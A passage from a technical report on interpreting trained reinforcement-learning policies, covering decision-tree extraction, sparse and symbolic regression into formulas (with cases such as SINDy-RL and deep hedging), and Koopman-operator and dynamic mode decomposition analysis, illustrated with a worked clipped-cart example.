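Following a tree from the top to a single action gives a short explanation of that action, even if the tree is large. A balanced tree with 769 nodes needs only about nine tests per decision. Understanding the whole policy is much harder. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the individual actions of deep VIPER trees are explainable, but that the trees are not interpretable because nobody could work through their computations unaided. Bastani and colleagues' tree for HalfCheetah earned 96% of its teacher's return with 9,757 nodes,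 more than twice the number of weights in the small network described at the start of this report.

A decision tree that assigns a constant action to each leaf needs many leaves to approximate a policy with continuous actions. To stay within 0.01 of the clipped cart rule everywhere, it needs 100, because the actions cover a range of 2 and each leaf can cover only 0.02 of it. If the leaves may contain linear formulas, three are enough.

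A tree may also be short because its features are complicated. In the DoorKey rules, "move towards the key" relies on a shortest-path search that runs every time the rule does. For a similar game, Garrido-Merchán prints a list of eight rules, but the complete program has 133 lines. The rules are easy to read because the navigation code is in the features, and they give no evidence that the network searches for paths in the same way. The MsPacman trees described earlier have the opposite problem, because they test features identified only by number.

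Even a small tree with clear features may be one of many that fit the data equally well. Gross and colleagues trace this problem, the Rashomon effect, to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, who observed that equally well-fitting models can differ in which variables appear to matter. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) shows near-optimal trees for several prediction problems, and trees for the same problem differ in their rules and sizes. The cart's two matching sensors cause the same difficulty. The three-leaf tree from the section on proofs can be written in eight ways, because each of its two tests can use either sensor and either test can come first. Some of these versions use only the first sensor, and others use only the second.

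The size of a tree also depends on which good policy it has to copy. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a maze in which every move has a 10% chance of slipping sideways. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average, and a tree needs four levels of tests to represent it. The best tree with only two levels takes 13.3 steps, 4% more. It goes around a staircase-shaped part of the maze and makes poor moves if it ends up inside. An imitation method given the optimal policy would use tests on that staircase, even though a good two-level tree hardly ever goes there.

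In some of their other problems, a two-level tree can represent an optimal policy, but even five levels are too few for the optimal policy that a standard solver happened to return. A large extracted tree is therefore poor evidence that the task needs a complicated policy. In a model with 1.5 million states, they cut an extracted tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. Their method needs exact transition probabilities, which are unavailable in most reinforcement-learning problems. The smaller tree also reveals less about the original policy, because the search selects for performance without trying to preserve that policy's choices.

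Hu and colleagues did not test whether people understand their programs. They warn that users may trust a program too much because its syntax is readable, even if nobody has checked how it behaves.

### Using the student instead of the network

Many of these objections are weaker if the tree replaces the network, because the tree is then the policy and a proof about it applies directly to the system in use. Chen and colleagues propose this for traffic signals, and cite uses of VIPER in autonomous vehicles and robotics. When several trees work together, a tree trained alongside expert networks may do badly once its neighbours are also trees. Chen and colleagues' method therefore weights each state by how much the whole team would lose from its worst joint action.

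This is a good argument for extracting trees, but the student is then a product of the teacher rather than an explanation of it. Bastani and colleagues used Z3 to find a flaw in the tree for simplified Pong, but they had no way of knowing whether the network had flaws of its own. A proof about the student applies to the teacher only if someone also shows that the two act alike in every state the proof relies on.

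Garrido-Merchán could make that comparison in a small game with a key and a door, because it has only 16,944 reachable states. The difference in return between teacher and student is exactly

J(teacher) − J(student) = Σ d(s) A(s) / (1 − γ), summed over the states where they disagree.

J is now a return, so higher is better. d(s) is the share of the teacher's discounted time spent in state s, and A(s) is the advantage of the teacher's action there, calculated from the student's values. Students of fully trained teachers disagreed with them in about 5% of states, weighted by d. The students scored 0.073 more than their teachers because every disagreement either helped or made no difference. A general worst-case bound would allow a loss of nearly 1,000, even though no return in the game exceeds 1.

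The study then edited programs extracted from teachers whose training had stopped early, keeping an edit only if it raised the return. After at most two edits, all 15 programs solved every layout of the game, and 14 had the best possible return. Their disagreement with their teachers, weighted by how often the teacher visits each state, rose from about 29% to 32%, so someone using one of these programs to predict what its teacher does would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

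## Distilling a policy into equations

An equation can describe an action that varies continuously with the state, which a decision tree with constant actions can only approximate in steps. To distill a trained network into an equation, researchers record the network's actions in many states and look for a formula that reproduces them.

Landajuela and colleagues (2021) instead searched for formulas by judging each on the reward it earned, so the formula was the policy from the start. Such a search has to try out every candidate. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, mention an earlier search that evaluated 30,000 formulas to find a rule for training neural networks. A distilled formula only has to match recorded actions, which is much quicker to check.

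### Fitting a fixed list of terms

In sparse regression, the analyst first chooses a library of functions, such as s, s² and sin s. Let Θ(s) be the row of their values in state s, and let Ξ hold the coefficients, with one column for each action. The model is

π(s) ≈ Θ(s)Ξ.

With the recorded states in S and the network's actions in Y, the fit minimises

‖Y − Θ(S)Ξ‖² + R(Ξ),

where R is a penalty that favours formulas with few terms. Finding the best small set of terms directly is impractical, since 55 candidate terms have about 4 × 10¹⁶ subsets. A common shortcut is sequentially thresholded least squares:

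1. Fit all the coefficients by least squares.
2. Remove every term whose coefficient is smaller than a chosen threshold.
3. Refit the terms that remain, and repeat until no more drop out.

Suppose an analyst records the cart's run from s = 5 and uses a library of s and s³. The first fit is a = −0.474s + 0.0117s³. A threshold of 0.05 removes the cubic term, and the refit gives

a = −0.267s.

The cubic term has a small coefficient but contributes 1.46 to the action at s = 5. If the analyst had measured distance in units of five, the coefficients would have been −2.37 and 1.46, and thresholding would have kept both terms. The variables therefore need a common scale before thresholding.

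With the action limit applied, the line returns −63.8 from s = 5, only 7% worse than the teacher's −59.6. From s = 1 it returns −2.32 against −1.62, which is 43% worse. Near the mark, the line closes 27% of the distance at each step, while the teacher closes 62%. Testing the formula only from s = 5 would hardly reveal this weakness, because the limit corrects the line's actions at 5 and 4, and most of the penalty comes from the early steps.

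The slope is wrong because each state influences it in proportion to s², and the four saturated states account for 98% of that influence. A run from s = 1 contains no saturated states, so fitting a line to it would give exactly −0.618s. That formula matches the teacher everywhere once the limit is applied to its output. If the limit is applied outside the network, the analyst can get the same formula from the longer run by recording the network's output before the limit is applied.

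### Searching over expression trees

Symbolic regression also searches for the form of the equation. It writes each formula as a tree, with operations such as × and max at the branches and variables or constants at the ends. The formula −0.267s has three nodes: a multiplication, a constant and s. A program such as PySR starts with a population of trees, then changes random nodes, swaps branches between trees and tunes the constants. For each length, it keeps the formula f with the lowest error,

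Σ (π(sᵢ) − f(sᵢ))², summed over the recorded states.

The resulting curve shows how much accuracy each extra node adds. The table compares some candidates for the cart, fitted to a 100-step run from s = 5. The returns and the last column account for the action limit.

| Formula | Nodes | Average squared error | Return from 5 | Return from 1 | Action at s = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1 | 0.042 | Falls without limit | Falls without limit | −0.05 |
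| −0.267s | 3 | 0.0052 | −63.8 | −2.32 | −1 |
| tanh(−0.76s) | 4 | 0.0001 | −59.9 | −1.63 | −1 |
| max(−0.618s, −1) | 5 | 0 | −59.6 | −1.62 | −1 |
| s(−0.474 + 0.0117s²) | 9 | 0.0009 | −61.7 | −1.70 | 0.7 |

The cubic would not appear on the curve, because two shorter formulas fit better. But the search can find them only if the analyst allows tanh or max as an operation.

The analyst must then pick one formula from the curve. One common rule is to take, among the formulas with errors close to the lowest, the one where the last added nodes reduced the error most sharply. Another is to take the shortest formula whose error is within a set margin of the lowest, such as 10%. Goldie and colleagues, who distilled training rules for agents rather than policies, got better results by ignoring length and taking the formula with the lowest error. However, *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt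 Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that, for equations of motion, a formula with a complexity of 23 followed whole trajectories more closely than the formula with the best pointwise fit, which had a complexity of 30. It is therefore safer to shortlist several formulas and run each in the environment.

### SINDy-RL

In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) applied sparse regression to three trained policies. One swings a pole up from hanging and balances it on a moving cart. Its network has 4,674 parameters, and the regression approximates it with a cubic polynomial that has at most 55 coefficients. From 15 slightly different starts, the polynomial's median return was about 1% higher than the network's.

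The 55 coefficients are far fewer than the network has, but still too many to understand at a glance. According to the appendix, the fitted policies "did not end up being sparse", so the thresholding did not reduce them to a few terms.

The researchers compared six ways of choosing the states to fit:

- an even grid over the recorded range;
- the same grid, restricted to sines and cosines that a real angle can have;
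- recorded runs, with and without added noise;
- simulated runs from learned equations of motion, with and without added noise.

The simulated runs produced good formulas without further use of the original environment, and adding a little noise did no harm. Noise adds states just off the teacher's path, where the formula is likely to end up after a small mistake. For the labels, the researchers clipped the network's output at ±5 instead of the task's tighter limits, which allowed smoother formulas.

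The method did much worse on a cylinder in a flowing fluid. The agent observes the lift force and its rate of change, and rotates the cylinder to reduce drag. The network cut drag by 8.7%, while the formula cut it by only 3.7%. The network had learned to switch between full rotation one way and full rotation the other, with a very thin strip of gentler actions in between. A cubic cannot change that abruptly, so the formula's strip was too wide, and the formula often rotated the cylinder too gently.

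To see where a formula might be unreliable, Zolman and colleagues fitted 20 versions to resampled data. If ξ is the column of coefficients for one action, the variance of that action across the versions is

Var[a|s] = Θ(s) Cov(ξ) Θ(s)ᵀ.

On the cylinder, the variance was low along an S-shaped band around the loop that the controlled flow follows in the learned model. When the formula controlled the full simulation, the flow left this band after about three seconds and then returned to it only with difficulty. Labelling the states that the formula itself reaches, as DAgger does, might have helped.

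These maps show only how much the fitted versions disagree, and versions of the same form can all be wrong together. For the cart's straight line, the variance is s² times the variance of the slope. The map would therefore show 25 times as much variance at s = 5 as at s = 1, even though the line, with the limit applied, is exactly right at 5 and wrong by 0.35 at 1.

The revised paper, *SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues, 2025), adds a flow around three cylinders. The formula uses a quadratic library of 66 terms. If each cylinder's rotation has its own coefficients, the formula has up to 198 of them, compared with over 5,000 parameters in the network. The researchers trained at a Reynolds number of 100, a measure of how strongly a fluid's momentum outweighs its viscosity. They then ran both policies at 150, 250 and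 350, where the uncontrolled flow is chaotic, and the formula consistently received more reward than the network.

Something similar happened when the researchers trained the pole-balancing agent for too long. The network became unstable near the upright position, while a formula fitted to it stayed stable and had a median return about 20% higher. In both cases the formula controls the system better than the network does, but it does not show the network's weakness.

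### Hedging options

*What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (Zernikov, 2026) applies symbolic regression to agents that manage the risk of holding a call option, the right to buy the S&P 500 index at a fixed price. Each agent offsets changes in the option's value by selling some of the index short, which makes money when the index falls. The standard amount to sell is the Black-Scholes delta, which is how much the option's price should change per unit change in the index if volatility stays the same. The agents choose their own amount each day for 21 trading days, and the reward penalises daily losses but ignores the size of daily gains.

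Zernikov did not ask the search to rediscover the Black-Scholes formula. It only had to find a correction g:

hedge = clip(Δ_BS + g(m, τ, σ), 0, 1).

Here m is the forward price of the index divided by the option's strike price, τ is the time left until the option expires, and σ is the volatility implied by the option's price. The network also receives its current holding, which the formula leaves out. The experiment had no trading costs, so the holding should not affect the best hedge.

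For each test year from 2015 to 2023, Zernikov trained an agent on data ending two years earlier and used the year in between to choose the shortest formula with an error within 10% of the lowest. The chosen formulas averaged 9.6 nodes. Always choosing the best fit would have raised that average to 16.6 and reduced the average error only from 0.021 to 0.020.

The 2016 formula is

g = σ(eᵐ − 2.949).

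When m is 1 and volatility is 20%, the correction is −0.046, so a Black-Scholes hedge of 0.50 becomes 0.454. The reduction makes economic sense. A full Black-Scholes hedge can be too large because volatility usually rises when the index falls, which limits the drop in the option's price.

The table gives the results for each year. The last column comes from combining the paper's yearly comparisons.

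| Year | Nodes | Formula's average error | Agent's average change to Black-Scholes | Agent's reward minus Black-Scholes | Formula's reward minus Black-Scholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6 | 0.023 | −0.036 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 2016 | 6 | 0.017 | −0.035 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2017 | 3 | 0.036 | −0.009 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2018 | 6 | 0.019 | −0.026 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 2019 | 3 | 0.023 | −0.027 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2020 | 10 | 0.025 | −0.052 | −0.5 | 1.9 |
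| 2021 | 19 | 0.014 | −0.033 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2022 | 16 | 0.012 | −0.045 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| 2023 | 17 | 0.020 | −0.019 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The formulas' hedges had an average correlation of 0.995 with the agents' hedges, but most of that comes from the Black-Scholes delta they share. The agents' net change to the delta averaged about 0.031, so the formulas' average error of 0.021 is large by comparison. In 2017, the error was four times the net change. A better measure of fidelity would compare only the formulas' and agents' changes to the delta.

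The formula for 2022 had the smallest error, but it was the only one to earn less than the agent it was distilled from. The index fell by nearly 20% that year, and on more than half of the days the index and the option both lost value. On those days the agent held a smaller short position than the Black-Scholes hedge and recovered 92% of the option's average loss, while the hedge recovered slightly more than all of it. The formula recovered slightly less than the agent. In 2023, the final profits of both the agent and the formula had significantly higher variance than those of Black-Scholes.

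On average, the formulas earned more reward than their teachers, although almost half of that gain came from 2020. Zernikov suggests that distillation smooths out irregularities in the networks. Six of the nine selected formulas were fitted to an already smoothed version of the agent. Smoothing alone changed the hedge by only 0.006 on average, but raised the average reward advantage over Black-Scholes from 0.53 to 0.67.

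### Choosing an order for polynomial terms

In *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations*, Bunch, Ergür and colleagues (2026) report a case in which distillation failed. A Gröbner basis rewrites a system of polynomial equations in a form that is easier to solve. The computing time depends on how the algorithm orders the terms, and a list of weights, one per variable, can define this order. The researchers trained agents to choose the weights. On synthetic systems, the agents' orders beat GrevLex, the usual default, 94.78% of the time and improved a measure of computational effort by 11.7% on average.

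They then tried to predict the weights from the exponents in the equations, using more than 100 systems on which the agents had beaten the default orders. They fitted a separate formula for each weight and also trained soft decision trees, which blend their branches instead of choosing one. The trees had low error on the training data but did poorly on new systems. The formulas beat GrevLex on some systems and lost to it on others.

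Bunch and colleagues conclude that the agents use geometric structure too complex for simple formulas, and that the task needs deep reinforcement learning, but the experimental set-up suggests a simpler explanation. Each agent specialises in one pattern of exponents, so the formulas had to generalise across separately trained agents from little more than a hundred systems. The weights are also a poor target for regression. Regions of weights lead to the same basis, so a large error may be harmless, while a small error that crosses a boundary between regions can abruptly change the amount of computation needed. Scoring each formula by the computation required under the order it produces would be fairer.

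Another of their experiments counts against the claim that the task needs deep reinforcement learning. On a biological model with 19 variables, simulated annealing, a classical search method with no neural network, beat GrevLex every time and improved the cost measure by 93% on average. The agents beat GrevLex 91.6% of the time, with an average improvement of 55% when they did.

The trees and formulas used only a few of the exponents, which the researchers take as a sign that a few terms largely determine the best order. This is weak evidence, at least for the formulas, because the method favours short expressions whatever the network uses.

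### Smoother teachers

If formulas struggle to copy irregular networks, one remedy is to train smoother networks. Dhar, Fong and Motani tested this in *Teaching the Teacher* (2026, first posted in 2025) on 20 regression datasets, including ones on house prices and fuel consumption. They trained each network with a penalty on the size of its Jacobian, then distilled it with symbolic regression. On the California housing data, the ordinary network's Jacobian had an average norm of 35, compared with 0.63 for a formula fitted directly to the data.

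The penalty raised the formulas' R², the share of variation they explain, by an average of 0.053. Three datasets improved by more than 0.2 each, which pulled up the average, and the median gain was about half as large. Limiting the size of the network's weights, which restricts how steeply its output can change anywhere, raised R² by an average of 0.036.

None of these networks was a reinforcement-learning policy. Policies trained with a Jacobian penalty, like the walking controllers described earlier, might also be easier to turn into formulas, but the penalty could hurt performance on tasks that reward abrupt switching. Retraining also does not help explain a policy already in use. Zernikov's approach avoids this problem by smoothing a copy of the trained agent's actions, and an analyst can measure how far the smoothed copy differs from the original.

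### Different formulas for the same policy

*Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) notes that, in symbolic regression generally, an expressive formula can reach a low error even if its structure is wrong.

Zernikov's 2016 formula contains an exponential, but the paper also gives a straight-line approximation:

σ(eᵐ − 2.949) ≈ 2.718σ(m − 1.085).

For m between 0.85 and 1.15 and a volatility of 20%, the two versions differ by less than 0.007. This is well below the formula's average error of 0.017, so we cannot tell from the data which version is closer to the network. The exponential is therefore not evidence of how the network computes its hedge. The features both versions share, such as a smaller hedge near m = 1, are better supported.

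Sometimes different coefficients give exactly the same policy. The pole-balancing formula takes the cart's position x and the sine and cosine of the pole's angle θ. Since sin²θ + cos²θ = 1,

x sin²θ + x cos²θ − x = 0

in every state. Adding any multiple of this expression changes three coefficients but no actions, so an analyst cannot read the importance of x from its coefficient alone. The fitting method settles on one version, for instance the one with the smallest coefficients, for reasons unrelated to the network. It is more informative to compare what the formulas do, including their slopes, over states that the agent actually visits.

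### Beyond the recorded states

The cart's cubic gets better returns than the straight line from both s = 5 and s = 1. But beyond about s = 6.4 its s³ term dominates and the action changes sign, so a cart starting at s = 7 moves away from the mark and never returns. The straight line fits the data less well but brings the cart back from any distance. Polynomials of higher degree generally carry this risk, because their leading terms grow fastest outside the range of the data, where the fit is unconstrained.

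The three-cylinder formula shows that a polynomial can also work well in conditions it was not fitted to. An analyst cannot tell from a good fit on the recorded states whether a formula will work elsewhere, but can test it by running it from more distant states. If the purpose is to explain the network, the analyst should also compare the formula's actions with the network's in those states.

### Many inputs

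A cubic library for n variables has (n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/6 terms, including the constant. That gives 56 terms for the pole's five observations and 1,140 for the 17 variables of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each of the robot's six motors needs its own coefficients, so without effective thresholding, the formula would have more coefficients than a policy network with two layers of 64 units.

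Zolman and colleagues kept their libraries small by compressing the observations first. For the three cylinders, they combined 70 sensor readings into a few weighted sums that captured most of the variation. The resulting formula is short, but each variable mixes many sensors, so a reader also has to understand those mixtures.

Symbolic regression has similar trouble with many inputs. In Goldie and colleagues' experiments, it struggled with as few as eight. With a larger set, it produced simple, almost constant formulas that performed very badly. Even when it worked, the formulas often contained so many constants that their behavior was hard to see. The researchers did not try it on rules with memory, because giving a formula the last 20 values of 19 inputs would have meant 380 variables. A policy that remembers earlier observations would pose the same problem.

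The search is also harder when a policy outputs several actions. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which distils policies for controlling mobile networks, searches for a separate formula for each action because the number of joint formulas grows explosively with the number of actions. A later step enforces the constraints that link the actions, so a reader has to understand that step as well as the formulas to know what the system will do.

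## The Koopman operator and its approximation from data

An equation for the policy gives one action at a time, so finding the agent's position after 100 steps means applying it 100 times. For a linear closed loop, eigenvalues give the answer directly. Near the mark, for example, the cart's distance from it shrinks to 38.2% of its previous value at every step. In the 1930s Bernard Koopman proposed a way to use eigenvalues for nonlinear motion too, by following functions of the state, called observables, instead of the state itself.

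### A linear rule for nonlinear motion

Fix the policy, so that each state s has a next state s′. The Koopman operator K takes an observable g and returns a new one, whose value at s is the value g will have one step later:

(Kg)(s) = g(s′).

If the environment or the policy is random, the right-hand side becomes the expected value, E[g(s′) | s].

The clipped cart moves from 3 to 2. If g(s) = s² and h(s) = |s|, then (Kg)(3) = 4 and (Kh)(3) = 2. The observable g + h will be 6 after the step, which is the sum of the two. This works for all observables and all states, because

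K(αg + βh)(s) = αg(s′) + βh(s′) = α(Kg)(s) + β(Kh)(s).

The cart's motion is not linear. Doubling its position from 3 to 6 changes its next position from 2 to 5, whereas a linear rule would give 4. K is linear because it acts on observables. But there are infinitely many independent observables, so a finite matrix generally cannot represent K.

An eigenfunction φ is an observable that K merely multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λ:

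Kφ = λφ, and so φ(sₜ) = λᵗφ(s₀).

As with the closed-loop Jacobian's eigenvalues, the magnitude of λ gives the growth or decay per step. The angle of λ in the complex plane gives the rotation per step, so an oscillation repeats after 360° divided by that angle, measured in steps.

| Eigenvalue | What the eigenfunction's value does |
|---|---|
| 0.382 | Falls by 61.8% at each step |
| 1 | Stays the same |
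| 1.1 | Grows by 10% at each step |
| −0.5 | Halves and changes sign at each step |
| Size 0.9, angle 30° | Completes a cycle every 12 steps, shrinking to 28% of its size each time |

Near the mark, s becomes 0.382s, s² becomes 0.146s² and s³ becomes 0.056s³, so these three observables are eigenfunctions. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, prove that the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and that its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. The eigenvalue 0.146 is about 0.382², so it does not indicate a second process in the cart. An analyst with a long list of eigenvalues should first check whether some are products of others.

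The list of eigenvalues also depends on which observables the analyst permits. The function |s|^0.72 is continuous and halves at every step, so 0.5 is also an eigenvalue if observables only have to be continuous. If they must be smooth at the mark, only the whole-number powers of 0.382 remain.

The first of these, 0.382, is also the closed-loop Jacobian A at the mark. Differentiating φ(s′) = λφ(s) at s = 0 gives φ′(0)A = λφ′(0), so any eigenfunction with a nonzero slope at the mark must have λ = A. The slope of s² is zero there, so its eigenvalue can differ from A.

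Further out, where the policy saturates, s is no longer an eigenfunction, but it is possible to build one that is. Let φ(s) = s up to 1.618, and beyond that let φ(s) = φ(s − 1)/0.382, with the same values but negative on the left:

| Position s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(s) | 1 | 2.62 | 6.85 | 17.94 | 46.98 |

At each step, the cart moves one place to the left in this table and φ falls to 38.2% of its previous value. With z = φ(s), the rule z′ = 0.382z describes the clipped cart exactly from any starting point. It also proves that the cart always returns to the mark, since |φ| shrinks towards zero and is zero only there.

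To predict another observable t steps ahead, the analyst writes it as a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, g = Σ cᵢφᵢ, and multiplies each term by λᵢᵗ. The weights cᵢ are called Koopman modes. Near the mark, for example, (s + 1)² = 1 + 2s + s² becomes 1 + 2(0.382)ᵗs + (0.146)ᵗs². If the observable is the full state of a robot with 17 state variables, each mode is a list of 17 numbers showing which variables rise and fall together at the rate set by λᵢ.

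### The value function as a sum over eigenfunctions

Let r(s) be the reward the policy earns in state s. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy is then V = r + γKV, since KV is the value one step later. Rozwood and colleagues solve it for V:

V = (I − γK)⁻¹r = r + γKr + γ²K²r + …

where I leaves an observable unchanged. Each term is the discounted reward from a later step, so the series is the return. Near the mark r(s) = −(1 + 0.618²)s² = −1.382s², and K multiplies s² by 0.146, so with no discounting

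V(s) = −1.382s²/(1 − 0.146) = −1.618s².

This is the value found earlier from the Bellman equation. The series also gives the earlier value of −59.6 for a start at 5, where the policy saturates.

If the reward is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, Σcᵢφᵢ, each term contributes cᵢφᵢ/(1 − γλᵢ) to V. With γ = 0.99, a term with an eigenvalue of 0.99 is multiplied by about 50, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.146 is multiplied by 1.17. Terms that change slowly in the closed loop therefore tend to dominate a value map, even when they make up a small part of the reward.

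The formula applies to any fixed policy, so an analyst could use it to check a critic. Rozwood and colleagues use the operator during training. They write V as a weighted sum of library functions and, for each action, learn a matrix that predicts the functions' next values. The agent can then compare actions by multiplying matrices. Rozwood and colleagues added this to two existing algorithms, soft value iteration and soft actor-critic, and report state-of-the-art performance on a linear system, the chaotic Lorenz equations, flow past a cylinder and a randomly pushed particle with two stable positions. Both methods fix the form of the value function before training, so they are not post-hoc.

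### Dynamic mode decomposition

An analyst who has only recordings can estimate K by regression. The simplest method, dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), uses the state variables themselves as observables. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2025), in *Koopman-Based Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning With Application to Wireless Communications*, set out the steps for trained agents:

1. Put the recorded states in the columns of a matrix X and the states that followed them in Y. The aim is a matrix A that makes AX as close as possible to Y.
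2. Compute the singular value decomposition X ≈ UΣVᵀ, keeping only the r largest singular values.
3. Form the smaller matrix Ã = UᵀYVΣ⁻¹, which has r rows and r columns.
4. Find its eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors w. The eigenvalues estimate those of K.
5. Compute the mode for each nonzero eigenvalue, YVΣ⁻¹w/λ.

Step 2 saves computation when a state has thousands of entries, and it also discards directions in which the data barely vary. For the cart with two matching sensors, close to the mark, the rows of X are identical, so X has one nonzero singular value and DMD with r = 1 returns one eigenvalue, 0.382. In practice, rounding errors make the second singular value tiny instead of zero. If the analyst keeps it, step 3 divides by it, and the result includes a second eigenvalue that comes only from rounding errors. Truncation is also risky, because a wobble small enough for step 2 to discard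 may double at every step.

All four entries of the full matrix A = UÃUᵀ are 0.191, whichever sensor the policy uses, because DMD describes how the readings change and the two sensors' readings always change together.

Extended DMD replaces the state variables with a library of functions, as in sparse regression, and fits a matrix M that minimises

‖Ψ(Y) − Ψ(X)M‖²,

where each row of Ψ(X) holds the library's values in one recorded state. The eigenvectors of M give the weights that combine library functions into approximate eigenfunctions. With s, s² and s³ as the library and data from close to the mark, the method returns 0.382, 0.146 and 0.056 exactly. Polynomials, sines and cosines, and bumps centred on recorded states are common choices.

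Past readings can also stand in for variables that the analyst cannot record, a technique called delay embedding. Suppose a robot arm swings with an eigenvalue of size 0.9 and angle 30°, and the only recording is of its position x. DMD on x alone returns one real number, which cannot describe a swing. But the position obeys

xₜ₊₁ = 1.559xₜ − 0.81xₜ₋₁,

so DMD on the pair (xₜ, xₜ₋₁) recovers the eigenvalue and its mirror image at −30°. Delays help the saturated cart in the same way. While it moves at full strength, its next position is 2sₜ − sₜ₋₁, though this rule fails once the cart reaches the central zone.

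### Separating the actions from the environment

All these fits describe the policy and the environment together. To separate them, Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, include the recorded actions:

z′ ≈ Az + Ba,

where z is the list of measurements. The analyst stacks the measurements on top of the actions in one matrix, computes its truncated decomposition UΣVᵀ, and splits U into the rows for measurements, U₁, and the rows for actions, U₂. Then

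A = YVΣ⁻¹U₁ᵀ and B = YVΣ⁻¹U₂ᵀ.

For a large system, a second truncated decomposition, of Y, gives a smaller set of coordinates for A and B. If B is already known, *Dynamic mode decomposition for compressive system identification* (2017) gives a shortcut, which is to subtract Ba from the next measurements and run ordinary DMD on the result.

On the cart's run from 5, this method returns A = 1 and B = 1, the true equation of motion. The environment is linear, and all the nonlinearity comes from the policy. On a run from 1, however, the action is −0.618s at every step, so any A and B with A − 0.618B = 0.382 fit perfectly. The truncated fit picks the smallest such pair, A = 0.276 and B = −0.171. The negative B would mean that pushing the cart right moves it left. Adding small random pushes to the policy's actions while recording would remove this ambiguity.

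In the form Az + Ba, an action also has the same effect in every state. In a mixture of normal carts and carts with crossed wires, each cart moves according to s′ = s + wa, where w is 1 for normal carts and −1 for crossed ones. If the recorded pushes are random and half the carts are crossed, the best B is about zero, although every push moves a cart. Rozwood and colleagues multiply functions of the state by functions of the action, so their model can include wa. Adding more state functions does not always fix the problem, because *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) proves that an exact model of the form Az + Ba exists only for systems with a special structure.

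DMD with control has nonetheless worked well in model-predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023) calls its performance surprisingly good even on strongly nonlinear systems. Rozwood and colleagues suspect that the early successes of Koopman models in model-predictive control came more from the constant replanning than from the models' accuracy. If they are right, good control performance is weak evidence that the fitted eigenvalues describe the system.

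Tang (2026), in *Koopman-Nemytskii Operator of Nonlinear Controlled Systems and Its Learning for Controller Synthesis*, gives another reason to study the closed loop directly. In one example, the state x lies between −1 and 1 and follows dx/dt = x − 2x|x| + a. Holding the action a at 1 or −1 drives x to that same value, and with no action x settles at ½ or −½. No constant action makes 0 a stable resting point, but the feedback rule a = −clip(kx, −1, 1) does for any k ≥ 1. This would be hard to infer from eigenfunctions computed for constant actions, whereas eigenfunctions for similar feedback rules, such as k = 2 and k = 3, resemble each other.

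### One policy, three eigenvalues

For random systems, Termehchi and colleagues note, DMD's eigenvalues converge to those of K if the data are rich enough and the observables belong to a finite invariant subspace. A set of observables spans an invariant subspace if K turns each of them into a combination of the same set. Near the mark, s does this by itself. Over the clipped cart's whole range it does not, and DMD then returns

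λ = Σ sₜsₜ₊₁ / Σ sₜ²,

which depends on where the run starts:

| Start | Fitted eigenvalue | Predicted position after 10 steps | Actual position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| 5 | 0.733 | 0.22 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.858 | 2.16 | 0.38 |

The policy is the same in all three rows. Far from the mark, each step removes one unit, a small fraction of the distance, so a more distant start moves the eigenvalue closer to 1. All three values correctly imply that the cart returns, but someone comparing two identical agents from different starting points could easily conclude that one was more sluggish. Using φ from the table above instead of s would have given an eigenvalue of 0.382 every time, though constructing φ took full knowledge of the policy.

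Adding functions to the library can make the approximation worse. With a library of s and s³ and data from the run starting at 5, extended DMD gives the eigenvalues 0.565 ± 0.165i. Their magnitude is 0.588 and their angle is 16°, which describes an oscillation that repeats every 22 steps, although the cart never crosses the mark. The fitted model also predicts that from s = 1, s will become 0.54 and s³ will become −1.87, and no position satisfies both.

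Mezić and colleagues measure this kind of failure by the largest relative error that the model can make in one step, over all combinations of library functions. Their example has two variables:

x₁′ = 0.9x₁ and x₂′ = 0.4(sin x₂ + x₁²) + 0.01x₂².

A library of 1, x₁ and x₁² has zero error but does not predict x₂. Adding x₂ raises the worst error to 4.8%. Adding x₂² as well raises it to 82.3%, because the next value of x₂² involves terms such as x₁⁴ that the library lacks.

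The analyst can get the same measure from recorded data by fitting the model forwards and then backwards in time. If the library is invariant, the two fits are inverses of each other. For the cart starting from 1, the forward and backward eigenvalues are 0.382 and 2.618, with a product of 1. For the cart starting from 5, they are 0.733 and 1.341, with a product of 0.983, so the worst error is √(1 − 0.983), or 13%.

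Errors build up over longer predictions. Mezić and colleagues compared libraries on the Duffing oscillator, a standard test system with two stable resting points. Polynomials up to the fourth degree had the lowest average error over one step, but they predicted long runs poorly. One remedy is to recalculate the whole library from the predicted position every few steps, so that the s³ term again equals the cube of s.

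### Checking eigenvalues by their residuals

Eigenvalues that come from the approximation and not from the system are called spurious. *Beyond expectations* (2023) warns that they can persist even as the library grows, so repeating the fit with more functions is not a reliable test. Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke (2022), in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, check each eigenvalue λ and its approximate eigenfunction g against the data:

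res² = Σ |g(s′) − λg(s)|² / Σ |g(s)|².

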